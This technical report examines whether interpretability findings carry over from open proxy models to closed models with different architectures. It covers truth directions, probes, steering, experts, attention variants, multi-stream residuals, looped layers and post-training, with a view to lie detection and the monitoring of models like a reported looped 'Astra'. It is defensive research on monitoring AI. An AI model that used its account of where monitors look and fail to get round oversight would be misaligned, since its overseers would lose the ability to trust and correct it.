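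Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on toy networks that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. One network was dense, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense network also reconstructed its input slightly better. In the networks with experts, superposition changed gradually with the sparsity and importance of the features, whereas dense toy networks switch abruptly between leaving a feature out and representing it in superposition with others.

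Real language models show a similar pattern. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with dense layers in 12 models, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. They trained probes limited to one or a few neurons. In an expert, a single neuron was often almost enough to detect a concept, while in a dense layer the probe typically needed more. Probes worked better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, than on the dense OLMo-7B. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral's neurons were less clean than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only 6% of its experts.

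The comparison favours the mixtures of experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer or expert, so OLMoE's score is the best of 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B's is the best of only 32 layers. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent there, which makes the task easier. They defend this filtering as a way to measure the representation inside the expert, and it is a fair one, but it means that the result partly depends on the router.

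Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. They gave a language model passages in which an expert had a large effect on the residual stream and asked it for a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to pick out further passages. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The experts seemed to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects like biology.

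The labels were tested on sentences written for 30 OLMoE experts, to see whether they predicted effects on the output. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer to the expected word. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token in each layer, this shows little more than that the router had chosen the expert. The labels do seem to predict when an expert will run, because the router usually chose the expert on its own sentences but left it out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, close to the 87.5% expected by chance.

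Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached the opposite conclusion about whole experts. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters, so an expert with a single subject would have all 20 of its features in one cluster. The average expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters, compared with about 16.6 for features chosen at random. In OLMoE, the average expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters. One expert handled both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

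They offer two reasons why training might produce such odd combinations. One is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. The other is that developers train the router to use all experts about equally, which spreads each topic over many experts when a training batch contains only a few topics.

In Lasy and colleagues' test on gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on several SAE features had an F1 score of 0.49, while labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8, but on an easier test. Half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Only 15% of Lasy and colleagues' passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26.

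The two findings are largely compatible, because an expert can contain neurons that each represent one concept and still cover many unrelated concepts. For extrapolating to a closed model, it matters more that the combinations look arbitrary. Nothing suggests that another model would also group spices with preprocessor directives. A label for expert 17 in the proxy therefore can't be used to infer what expert 17 does in the target, even if both models have the same number of experts.

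Individual experts can still have a large effect on predictions within one model. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that switching off one expert cut the probability that a model would continue "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" with "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

### Adapting dictionaries and circuit tracing to experts

One way to apply an SAE to a mixture of experts is to train it on activations from the whole model, ignoring the experts. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) trained SAEs on DeepSeek-R1 activations to study how the model routes by meaning. The crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken applied to gpt-oss-20b also ignored which experts had run.

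Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, instead gave each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. The SAE could use only the dictionaries of the eight experts the router had chosen. After training on 10 million tokens, it reproduced 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A version of the same size that used only the router's ranking, and not which expert had run, reproduced 48.1%. Shuffling the separate dictionaries among the experts reduced the figure to 38.7%.

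Bistras and Johnson also trained transcoders, which predict an expert's output from its input and so describe what it computes. Separate dictionaries helped more here, reaching 43.2% against 34.7% for the same-sized version. Part of the gain arises because each expert can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert already narrows down the output. They haven't measured how large that part is, or tested whether the features are meaningful to people or have any causal effect.

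Circuit tracing is at an earlier stage. An attribution graph shows which parts of a model contributed to its output on one prompt, and by how much. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined a handful of these graphs for mixture-of-experts models with up to 512 experts per layer. The contributing features were spread unevenly across the experts, and there were signs that a single expert used small groups of neurons to represent several different features. In the last five layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, no routed expert contributed enough to stay in the graph. The paper leaves open whether those experts matter less or the method misses their contributions.

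Dictionaries tied to experts are less useful for comparing models than for studying a single model, because there is no reason for one model's experts to correspond to another's. The researcher would do better to look for her truth direction in the residual stream, which dense models also have.

### What the attention variants compute

In ordinary attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. At position t, it compares the query q(t) with the key k(j) of every token j so far to get the weights A(t, j), which sum to one, and outputs

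o(t) = Σ A(t, j) · v(j)

where v(j) is the value of token j. The weights A(t, j) are the token-to-token pattern from which Trott calculated the scores of 1-back heads. Most recent models change some part of this procedure to save memory or computation.

| Attention | What it computes | Is there a token-to-token pattern? | Is there an identifiable head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | Each head has its own queries, but groups of heads share keys and values | Yes, one per query head | Yes, but an edit to keys or values affects the whole group |
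| Latent | The model stores one compressed vector per token, from which each head rebuilds its keys and values | Yes | Yes, though all heads depend on the same compressed vector |
| Sliding-window | Ordinary attention over only the most recent tokens | Yes, within the window | Yes |
| Sparse-selection | A separate indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the heads attend to the best few | Yes, among the selected tokens | Yes, but the indexer does part of the searching |
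| Compressed (DeepSeek-V4) | The model merges neighbouring tokens into single entries, and the heads attend to those | Only in a short recent window; otherwise token to group | Yes, through its queries and outputs |
| Linear (Gated DeltaNet) | Each token updates a matrix of fixed size, which later tokens query | Not directly, but one can be calculated | Yes, but it doesn't correspond to an ordinary head |

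Heads in the first three kinds remain close to ordinary ones, though a sliding window limits how far back a head can attend. Windowed layers in gpt-oss have a 128-token window, so an induction head in one of them can't find an earlier occurrence of the current token 500 tokens back. A head in a full-attention layer would have to do that.

Sparse selection raises the same problem as expert routing. Editing an activation can change which tokens the indexer selects, and a token that isn't selected gets no attention weight, however well it matches a head's query.

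DeepSeek-V4 compresses context in two ways. Some layers merge small groups of tokens into entries, and each query attends only to the best-matching ones. Other layers merge much larger groups, and each query attends to all of the resulting entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of the Flash version select up to 512 entries, while another 20 use entries compressed 128 to 1. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that an entry depends on the text before it, unlike an ordinary token's key and value, which are stored separately. If a head attends strongly to an entry that covers 128 tokens, its attention weights don't show whether "Paris", "France" or something in the next sentence was responsible. The first two layers of the successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, use a sliding window and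 therefore keep an ordinary attention pattern.

Linear attention differs most. *HydraHead* (2026) gives the basic version, in which a matrix S stores everything the head has processed. Each token adds to it, and the current token reads from it with its query:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) · k(t)ᵀ
o(t) = S(t) · q(t)

Writing out the sum gives o(t) = Σ [k(j) · q(t)] · v(j), which mathematically defines a weight for each pair of tokens. These weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

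DeltaNet models also erase. In the standard layer described in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026), the update is

S(t) = S(t−1) · [I − β(t) · k(t) · k(t)ᵀ] + β(t) · v(t) · k(t)ᵀ

where every key has length 1 and β(t), between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the new token overwrites what the matrix holds. Suppose a head has stored "France" under a certain key, and a later token has the same key, the value "Italy" and β = 1. The first term deletes "France" and the second writes "Italy". A query equal to that key then returns only "Italy", whereas the basic version would return the sum of both. The weight of an earlier token therefore depends on every token in between. Gated DeltaNet also lets the whole matrix fade over time.

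The layer also uses a short convolution to mix each token's queries, keys and values with those of the tokens just before it. The convolution could perform the function of a 1-back head without any head attending to the previous token, so a researcher who looked for Trott's 1-back pattern might not find it.

Attention variants also differ in which interventions they allow. In ordinary attention, a researcher can block the connection between two tokens by setting one weight to zero. *Glance* (2026) notes that such masks work only in a hybrid model's full-attention layers, because a linear layer summarises all earlier tokens, in order, in a single state. Heads don't match one to one either, because linear attention typically uses fewer heads with larger states (*Neural Attention Search Linear*, 2026).

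### How hybrid models look things up

The best-known results about attention in transformers concern induction heads and retrieval heads. A retrieval head finds a needed fact in a long text and copies it to the output. Both kinds of head depend on looking back at exact earlier tokens. Linear attention layers do this poorly because they store earlier text in a state of fixed size, so hybrid models keep some ordinary attention layers among them. Bick and colleagues (2025) traced the lookup to a few heads and found that in hybrids its final step happens in the ordinary attention layers.

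Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, examined what linear-attention layers contribute. Their prompts listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and then asked for the value of one word. Qwen3.5-9B, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every ordinary attention layer, answered almost perfectly. When the researchers removed its upper layers, it guessed at random unless they kept every layer through layer 19, an ordinary attention layer they call the "reader".

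They then tested the three linear layers just before the reader, layers 16 to 18. They ran two prompts with the same list but different questions and copied these layers' output at the last token from one run into the other. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the other prompt. Copying the output of any other group of linear layers never had this effect. The three layers mainly determine what the reader searches for. When the researchers recomputed the reader's query without them, the reader lost most of its preference for the right entry. Recomputing the keys without them changed almost nothing.

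With the same three layers removed, the model still answered every question correctly, because two later attention layers found the answer instead. But the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one roughly halved. Someone who had only removed parts and counted correct answers would have concluded that these layers had nothing to do with the lookup.

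The mechanism also carried over between two separately trained families. Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet, and only 4 of its 40 layers have ordinary attention. The researchers fitted linear maps between the two families' activations and replaced layers of the small Granite model with the corresponding layers of the small Qwen model. The modified model answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when they removed the layers without replacing them. The reverse swap reached 95%. When they inserted Qwen's layers with the linear attention switched off, accuracy was only 28%, so most of the recovered accuracy depended on the linear attention.

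Swaps between the larger models were less consistent. Layers from Qwen3.5-9B worked in Granite 7B, which got 94% correct. Qwen3.5-9B with Granite's layers got 46% correct, compared with 75% for the intact Qwen model on the same test. Granite 7B uses two groups of linear layers for the job, while Qwen3.5-9B mostly uses one.

Scale makes a difference even within Qwen3.5. In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group of layers directs all the later lookups, but in the 27B and 35B models several groups share this role. When Zeng and colleagues removed these groups, the dense 27B model still answered every question correctly, while the 35B mixture-of-experts model got only 34% right. They didn't investigate whether the experts caused this difference.

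The study gives fairly good evidence that hybrids share an algorithm for this task, with linear layers forming the query and ordinary attention searching for the match, but it doesn't support naming the layer that does either job. Other hybrids may also divide the work differently. In the hybrid described in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), ordinary attention covers only a sliding window, and the recurrent layers must store everything older, so the reader that Zeng and colleagues found couldn't work there over longer distances. They also didn't test sparse-selection or compressed attention, so we can only infer what should happen to retrieval heads in a model like DeepSeek-V4 from its design.

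### Which findings should survive the unknown details

The table sorts findings from a proxy by whether they should hold for a target whose expert count and attention variant are unknown. "Tested" means someone has compared open models or intervened on them in a relevant way, and "argued" means the answer follows from how the designs work.

| Finding in the proxy | If the experts differ | If the attention differs | Basis |
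|---|---|---|---|
| A direction in the residual stream carries a piece of information | Should survive | Should survive | Partly tested: Jiralerspong and Bricken steered gpt-oss-20b with such a direction, and Zeng and colleagues moved information between hybrid families. Argued for truth |
| Steering along the direction changes the answer | May weaken or change | Should mostly survive | Tested that routes alone can change the output (Athmaram and colleagues). Argued for the truth direction |
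| The model looks up earlier tokens in a certain sequence of steps | Should mostly survive | May survive among similar hybrids | Tested on one task in two hybrid families. Argued for other designs |
| A head has a certain token-to-token pattern | Should survive in kind | Not in linear layers, and only in part with compression | Argued |
| A particular head does a job | Should not survive | Should not survive | Tested: the location varies even with the random seed (Trott) |
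| A particular neuron responds to a concept | Should not survive | Should not survive | Argued from the arbitrary numbering of neurons. Tested that experts and dense layers differ in how clean their neurons are (Herbst and colleagues) |
| A particular expert has a certain role | Should not survive | Should not survive | Argued from the mixed roles that Lasy and colleagues found |

The first row relies on all these designs still giving each token a vector that every layer adds to, though DeepSeek-V4's wider residual stream makes it less obvious where to look for a direction. The rows on heads cover only patterns and locations. Even if two models' attention patterns agree, the patterns may not show which tokens cause the answer.

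For the truth direction, the researcher can leave the information claim as it is. She needs to add a condition to the steering claim, because Marks and Tegmark steered along a truth direction in LLaMA-2, which is a dense model. She could write that steering should work on the target "unless changes in expert routing cancel its effect". She should drop any claim about which heads carry information from the city's name to the full stop, but she can still expect the information to get there by some means.

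Her test statements are too short to show some of the differences between attention variants. "The city of Paris is in France." has fewer than ten tokens, so it fits inside a 128-token window, and an indexer that can select 2,048 tokens will select all of them. On prompts this short, windowed and sparse-selection layers attend to the same tokens as ordinary attention. The differences appear in long texts, such as the record of an agent that has worked for hours, where a lie detector would be most useful. She should repeat her test with the statements placed thousands of tokens into a document and the evidence for or against them near the beginning.

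Qwen3.5 27B and 35B-A3B are convenient proxies for this because they have the same proportion of linear to ordinary attention layers, but only the second has experts. If long documents weaken the truth direction in both models, attention is the first thing to suspect. If they weaken it only in the 35B model, the cause could be the experts or the much smaller number of parameters that model uses per token.

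## When the residual stream is widened or layers are repeated

Most of the designs compared so far give each token a single vector, the residual stream, that all the layers add to, whatever kind of experts or attention they use. This is the main reason the researcher can expect a truth direction in her target without knowing how its layers work. Two recent changes affect this vector. DeepSeek-V4 and Tencent Hy4 carry several residual streams per token, and looped models send the stream through some of their layers more than once.

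### The sum behind the tools

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains that researchers can divide an ordinary transformer's prediction among its parts because the model's final state is a plain sum. For example, if the log-odds of TRUE over FALSE are 3.0, layer 20 might supply 1.9, the starting vector 0.2, and the other layers 0.9 combined. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as projecting one layer's output into the vocabulary. This works because the logits are a linear function of the sum if the final rescaling is held fixed.

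The logit lens uses the same sum without splitting it into parts. It takes the stream partway through the network and converts it into token probabilities as if it were the final state. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the result is what the model would predict if no later layer added anything. The tuned lens requires fewer assumptions because researchers first train a simple map for each layer that translates the layer's state into the form used at the final layer. Researchers have used such lenses to recover facts that a model was instructed not to disclose, so the lenses could be useful for studying lies.

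### Several streams with learned connections

A model with hyper-connections keeps n vectors per token instead of one. If these are the rows of a matrix X, the update at layer l, as *DeepSeek-V4* gives it, is

X(l+1) = B(l) · X(l) + C(l) · F(A(l) · X(l))

F is the layer's usual computation, such as attention or a set of experts. A contains n reading weights, which blend the streams into one vector of ordinary width for F to process. C contains n writing weights, which distribute the result over the streams. B is an n-by-n matrix that mixes the streams with each other. In an ordinary transformer, n, A, B and C all equal 1. DeepSeek-V4 recalculates A, B and C for each token from the current contents of the streams and a set of learned constants.

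Because B acts at every layer, its effects multiply. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams and no limits on B, and found that the mixing steps together could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. Their remedy, which DeepSeek used in V4, was to make B doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. To do this, the model exponentiates the raw values, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, but it reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6 times.

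The constraint keeps signals from growing, but they can still move between streams. Suppose a model has two streams, and B has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) at every layer. If a layer writes a vector to the first stream only, the next layer's mixing leaves 0.9 of it there and moves 0.1 to the second. The layer after that moves a little back, so the first stream holds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each step shrinks the difference between the two shares by a factor of 0.8, so after k layers the first stream holds

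(1 + 0.8^k) / 2

The first stream's share is 0.66 after five layers and 0.55 after ten, when the second stream holds the other 0.45. Xie and colleagues count attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers, so their ten layers are five by the usual count.

Real models may mix much less. According to *cmHC* (2026), the learned matrices in a related design, mHC-lite, often stay close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. With 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the split would be 0.91 to 0.09 after ten layers, but would still reach 0.60 to 0.40 after 80. *cmHC* also reports that the matrices stay close to whichever rearrangement of the streams their initial values favour. If that rearrangement swaps streams at each layer, a researcher who follows "stream 1" through the model will see different contents at each layer.

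### What several streams do to the tools

Over the whole network, the final state of a model with hyper-connections is

X(L) = B(L−1) … B(0) · X(0) + Σ B(L−1) … B(l+1) · C(l) · o(l)

where o(l) is the output of layer l. Every layer's output therefore reaches the end with its own weights, and these differ from one prompt to the next. To use direct logit attribution, the researcher has to record the matrices during the run and multiply them together. Suppose that in the two-stream example the model takes its answer from the first stream alone, and that a layer ten steps from the end writes something there worth 2.0 in log-odds. If she ignored the mixing, she would credit that layer with 2.0 when only 1.1 arrives.

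In one case the mixing hardly matters. Because the columns of B sum to 1, mixing doesn't change the total of the streams. If the model merges its streams at the end by adding them with equal weights, all the B matrices cancel:

sum of final streams = sum of starting streams + Σ c(l) · o(l)

Here c(l) is the sum of layer l's writing weights. The formula is the ordinary sum with one extra number per layer. It is approximate because the 20 rounds of rescaling leave the column sums slightly off, and these errors build up to the factor of 1.6 in Xie and colleagues' model. It also fails if the model weights its streams unequally when merging them at the end, so she should check that step in the code first.

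To use the logit lens, a researcher has to choose what to decode: a single stream, the sum of all the streams, or whatever combination the model itself uses at the end. These choices can give different predictions. A tuned lens avoids the choice because it can be trained on all the streams together.

She has a similar choice of input for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If she joins four streams end to end, the input is four times as wide. If she uses the blended vector A · X, the width is normal, but each layer blends the streams differently. A feature stored mainly in one stream could seem to disappear at a layer where that stream has little weight in the blend and reappear at the next layer.

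The simplest way to steer is to add the same vector v to every stream. Mixing leaves it unchanged because the rows of B sum to 1 (0.9v + 0.1v = v), whereas a vector added to one stream gradually spreads to the others. But each later layer receives v multiplied by the sum of its reading weights. Each weight in *DeepSeek-V4* lies between 0 and 1, so with four streams the sum can be anything from 0 to 4, while in an ordinary transformer it is always 1. The model also calculates the reading weights A, the mixing matrix B and the writing weights C from the streams, so adding v can change how later layers read and write, much as it can change which experts run. A researcher can separate this effect from the direct effect of v by reusing the matrices from the unsteered run.

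### Whether the streams do different jobs

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, held the mixing matrices fixed in this way to find out what each stream contributes. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. At each layer in turn, they set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 repaired 81% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 2 repaired 75%. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82%, but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%, although the two streams' activations were fairly similar.

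So a truth probe might work equally well on two streams even though the model relies more on one of them. The researcher couldn't easily test this in Peng and colleagues' model, because it passed their knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts about facts.

Some models have several streams but don't mix them. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preview version of Hy4 sets B to the identity matrix, so each stream is a sum of layer outputs multiplied by the writing weights. A write can spread from one stream to another in V4-Pro, as in the example, but not in the Hy4 preview. DeepSeek-V4's successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uses another variant, Single-Pass mHC.

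Zhang and colleagues also tested what the mixing is worth by training otherwise similar 15-billion-parameter models:

| Residual design | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary single stream | 52.4 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic mixing | 55.0 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 55.4 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixing | 56.2 |

Xie and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of hyper-connections to mixing, but they measured mixing without the doubly stochastic constraint, so their result may not conflict with this one. Zhang and colleagues found that either unconstrained mixing or learned reading and writing weights alone gives most of the gain, and that the constraint removes much of what mixing adds. When they trained a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the normal learning rate, training became unstable with constrained mixing but not without mixing. If developers of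 closed models get similar results, they have good reason to leave mixing out, which would make their models easier to analyse. An outsider still couldn't tell which version a closed model uses.

### Layers that run more than once

Looped transformers usually keep a single stream. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the effective depth of such a model as

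L(eff) = L(fixed) + T · L(loop)

where L(fixed) layers run once and L(loop) layers run T times. The table applies this to three looped models that Raschka describes and to GLM-5.4 from his architecture gallery.

| Model | Layers run once | Repeated layers | Passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| GLM-5.4 | 50 | 28 | 2 | 106 |
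| Huginn, 3.5B (2025) | 4 | 4 | Adjustable, for example 32 | 132 |

GLM-5.4 was converted from the ordinary GLM-5 design, but Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting a trained one. They chose two passes because additional passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

Loops also differ in how the prompt reaches later passes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) distinguishes carry loops, where later passes receive the prompt only through the looped state, from re-read loops, where the model supplies the prompt again on every pass. Ouro has a carry loop and Huginn has a re-read loop. At the start of each pass, Huginn concatenates the state from the previous pass with the output of its first two layers and applies a learned linear map to the result.

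If the state goes straight from the last layer back to the first, the final state is still a plain sum. In a model like Nanbeige, that sum would include 44 layer outputs, two from each block. Direct logit attribution would work as usual, except that every block would get two scores. A normalisation step between passes would rescale all the earlier terms. In Huginn, a linear map transforms the accumulated state at the start of every pass, so researchers have to trace each contribution through these maps, as they would through mixing matrices.

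### One layer, several states

In a looped model, layer 11 produces a different activation on each pass because it applies the same weights to a different state. Its attention keys and values also differ, so each head has a separate attention pattern on every pass, and Trott's score for a 1-back head would have a separate value for each. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried reusing the first pass's keys and values on the second. This halved the memory needed to store them but made the model worse, which suggests that the second pass depends on having its own keys and values.

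Repeating layers can cause errors in ordinary research code. Researchers often record or change activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever the layer it is attached to runs. In a looped model, the hook runs on every pass. If it saves activations under the layer's name, the last pass may overwrite the earlier ones. If it adds a steering vector v, up to 4v can build up in the residual stream over four passes. A researcher who then compared Ouro with an ordinary model might conclude that Ouro's truth direction had an unusually strong effect, when she had only added more of the vector. She should steer on one pass at a time, and also try adding v/4 on each of the four passes.

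A steering vector added once can act repeatedly in a model that loops over the same layers. Huginn feeds the output of its first two layers into the loop on every pass, so a vector added to that output enters each time. If a researcher instead adds the vector to the looped state, later passes combine the changed state with the original prompt, which may weaken the effect.

Repetition also lets one set of weights perform two functions. Suppose a state consists of three numbers that measure how strongly the model represents the city, its country, and the statement as true. On each pass, the same matrix adds the first number to the second and the second to the third, using their values at the start of the pass.

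| | City recognised | Country recalled | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The matrix only recalls the country on the first pass, but on the second it also produces the verdict. An ordinary model could use a separate layer for each step, and the researcher could remove one without affecting the other. If she removes the matrix from the looped model, both steps are lost. If she removes only the connection from the second number to the third, the first pass doesn't change, so studying that pass alone would miss the connection's effect. Circuit analysis based on the weights therefore has to specify the pass as well as the layer.

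Repeating layers can make a model easier to interpret. Ouro has a learned exit gate that can take the model's output from any of its four passes, so the state at the end of each pass should be in a form the output layer can use. That makes the logit lens more trustworthy at those points than halfway through an ordinary model. According to Raschka, the released code runs all four passes before choosing an exit, so a researcher can record all of them.

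Other designs vary the number of passes from token to token. In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, a 2025 design that Raschka also describes, a router can send one token through the repeated layers once and another three times. If the full stop at the end of a statement leaves the loop after one pass, a truth probe trained on second-pass activations has no input at that token.

### What researchers have found inside looped models

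*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a fixed cycle. After enough passes, the state at a given layer is much the same from one pass to the next, though it still changes between layers. The study also found that each pass repeats the stages of processing that an ordinary model goes through once, from its first layer to its last.

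That would change what "the middle layers" means for a truth probe. If truth behaves like the other stages, it should be easiest to read around the middle of each pass. In Ouro, this would be near layer 24 on all four passes. The midpoint of the whole computation would be a bad place to probe, because the second pass ends and the third begins there. Once the state has settled into a cycle, a probe trained on one pass should also work on the next.

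*From Growing to Looping* (2026) found a similar pattern in two looped models. One ran a block of four layers six times. The other had ordinary layers before and after a repeated four-layer block. In both, the amount that attention added to the residual stream rose and fell with each pass through the block. The looped models also relied more on their later layers than an ordinary transformer did.

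The same study found that swapping single layers harmed the fully looped model considerably more than the others on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and keeping track of variables. A large effect from changing a layer in a looped proxy therefore isn't good evidence that the corresponding layer in an ordinary model matters as much.

The number of passes needed to reach a stable state probably depends on the task. Raschka reports that Huginn's scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, mostly levelled off after about eight passes, while its scores on maths and coding tests improved with more. This suggests testing the truth direction on different kinds of statement. The state may settle early for "The city of Paris is in France" and later for a statement about a sum, just as arithmetic needed later layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

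### How much the looping itself matters

One view is that only the effective depth matters. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites the commentator thebes, who argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. The post adds a guess that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights between passes limits what it can compute. Thebes's claim seems right for probes, since both models produce 64 sets of activations and a researcher can train a probe on any of them. It is less convincing for circuit analysis, because the looped model has half as many weights to study but a researcher may have to work out two roles for each.

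Greenblatt's point about an adjustable number of passes rests on another view, which gives more weight to what can happen after training. A looped model can sometimes become deeper without new layers, which an ordinary 64-layer model can't do. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training, and according to the post, the model could use 64 afterwards, although they had seldom trained it with that many.

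Not every looped model can do this. The post includes a literature summary by the AI model Claude Fable, based on papers that the post's author had mostly not read. According to the summary, one study found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of passes used in training. Larger models have also tended to use fewer passes, according to the summary, and the largest looped model it covered, the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, used only two.

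The two views are compatible, because the first compares models with a fixed number of passes and the second concerns what happens if that number changes. If the number is fixed, the researcher can treat a looped model much like a deeper ordinary one, as long as she labels each activation with its pass. If it might change, she should repeat her tests at several settings. Huginn is suited to this because she can run it with 8, 32 and 64 passes and check whether the same truth direction works each time.

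### If the report about Astra is right

If GPT-6 Astra repeats layers, as The Information reported, the researcher's evidence from ordinary models would still be relevant, because a looped model also carries information through a residual stream. But she should also study looped proxy models before making a claim about Astra. In Nanbeige, for example, she could train a truth probe after each of the 44 block applications and test each probe at all the other points.

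| Result in looped proxies | What she could claim about a looped target |
|---|---|
| One direction works in the middle of every pass | Truth is probably readable, and one probe might serve for several passes |
| Each pass has its own direction | Truth is probably readable, but a monitor would need a probe for each pass |
| A direction appears only on the last pass | Truth may be readable, but this could depend on the number of passes |
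| Ordinary models have a direction and looped ones don't | Nothing, unless the target turns out not to loop |

Choosing the looped proxy would involve a compromise between matching Astra's design and matching its number of passes. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information described OpenAI's approach as similar to Huginn's, which would make Huginn the closest match in design. But Huginn often runs dozens of passes, while Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth suggests only a few. Nanbeige and Ouro are closer in number of passes, but Ouro, and possibly Nanbeige, has the other kind of loop. If a truth direction appears in all three, the researcher doesn't have to decide which resembles Astra most.

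But all three have fewer than four billion parameters, so if Nanbeige differs from LLaMA-2-70B, she can't tell whether size or looping caused the difference. She should compare each looped model with an ordinary one of about the same size. GLM-5.4 and GLM-5.2 would be a much larger pair, if she can get the weights of both.

She would also have to word her steering claim more carefully. "Adding the direction at the middle layer changes the verdict" could describe several interventions in a looped model, so she would have to name the passes on which she added the direction and its strength on each. She can't recommend a layer and pass for monitoring Astra itself, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which layers repeat, if any, or how many times.

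## When post-training differs

A proxy with the same layers, experts, attention and number of passes as the target could still work differently inside if the two models were trained differently after pretraining. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines which attempts it learns from.

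### What developers keep to themselves

Developers often name these stages but leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat them. They rarely publish exactly what the RL rewards or the environments (the simulated tasks and tools the model practises on), and they say little about how much computing power each stage used. Anthropic has published a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have, but not the full training data and rewards behind it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss doesn't list the rewards either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) points out that even customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models through its API don't learn how the procedure works.

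Suppose a base model, meaning a model after pretraining but before post-training, represents both whether a statement is true and whether the user believes it. Two developers then post-train copies of it, and copy A learns to base its verdict on the statement's truth, while copy B learns to base it on the user's belief.

| Statement | User believes it | Verdict of A | Verdict of B |
|---|---|---|---|
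| True | Yes | TRUE | TRUE |
| False | No | FALSE | FALSE |
| False | Yes | FALSE | TRUE |

If the users in the training conversations are always right, the case in the last row never occurs and both copies get perfect scores. A truth probe works on both, but steering along the truth direction changes only A's verdict. Both models therefore contain the information, but only A relies on the direction.

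### One base model, several kinds of training

To isolate the effect of training, researchers train copies of the same base model in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method. They then computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

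In all three families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The reasoning version differed most from the other two. The parts of the model that mattered for refusal also changed. In Llama, the largest patching effect after ordinary SFT was in a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After reasoning training, the largest effect was in the feed-forward part of layer 31, and after preference training it was spread over several feed-forward parts.

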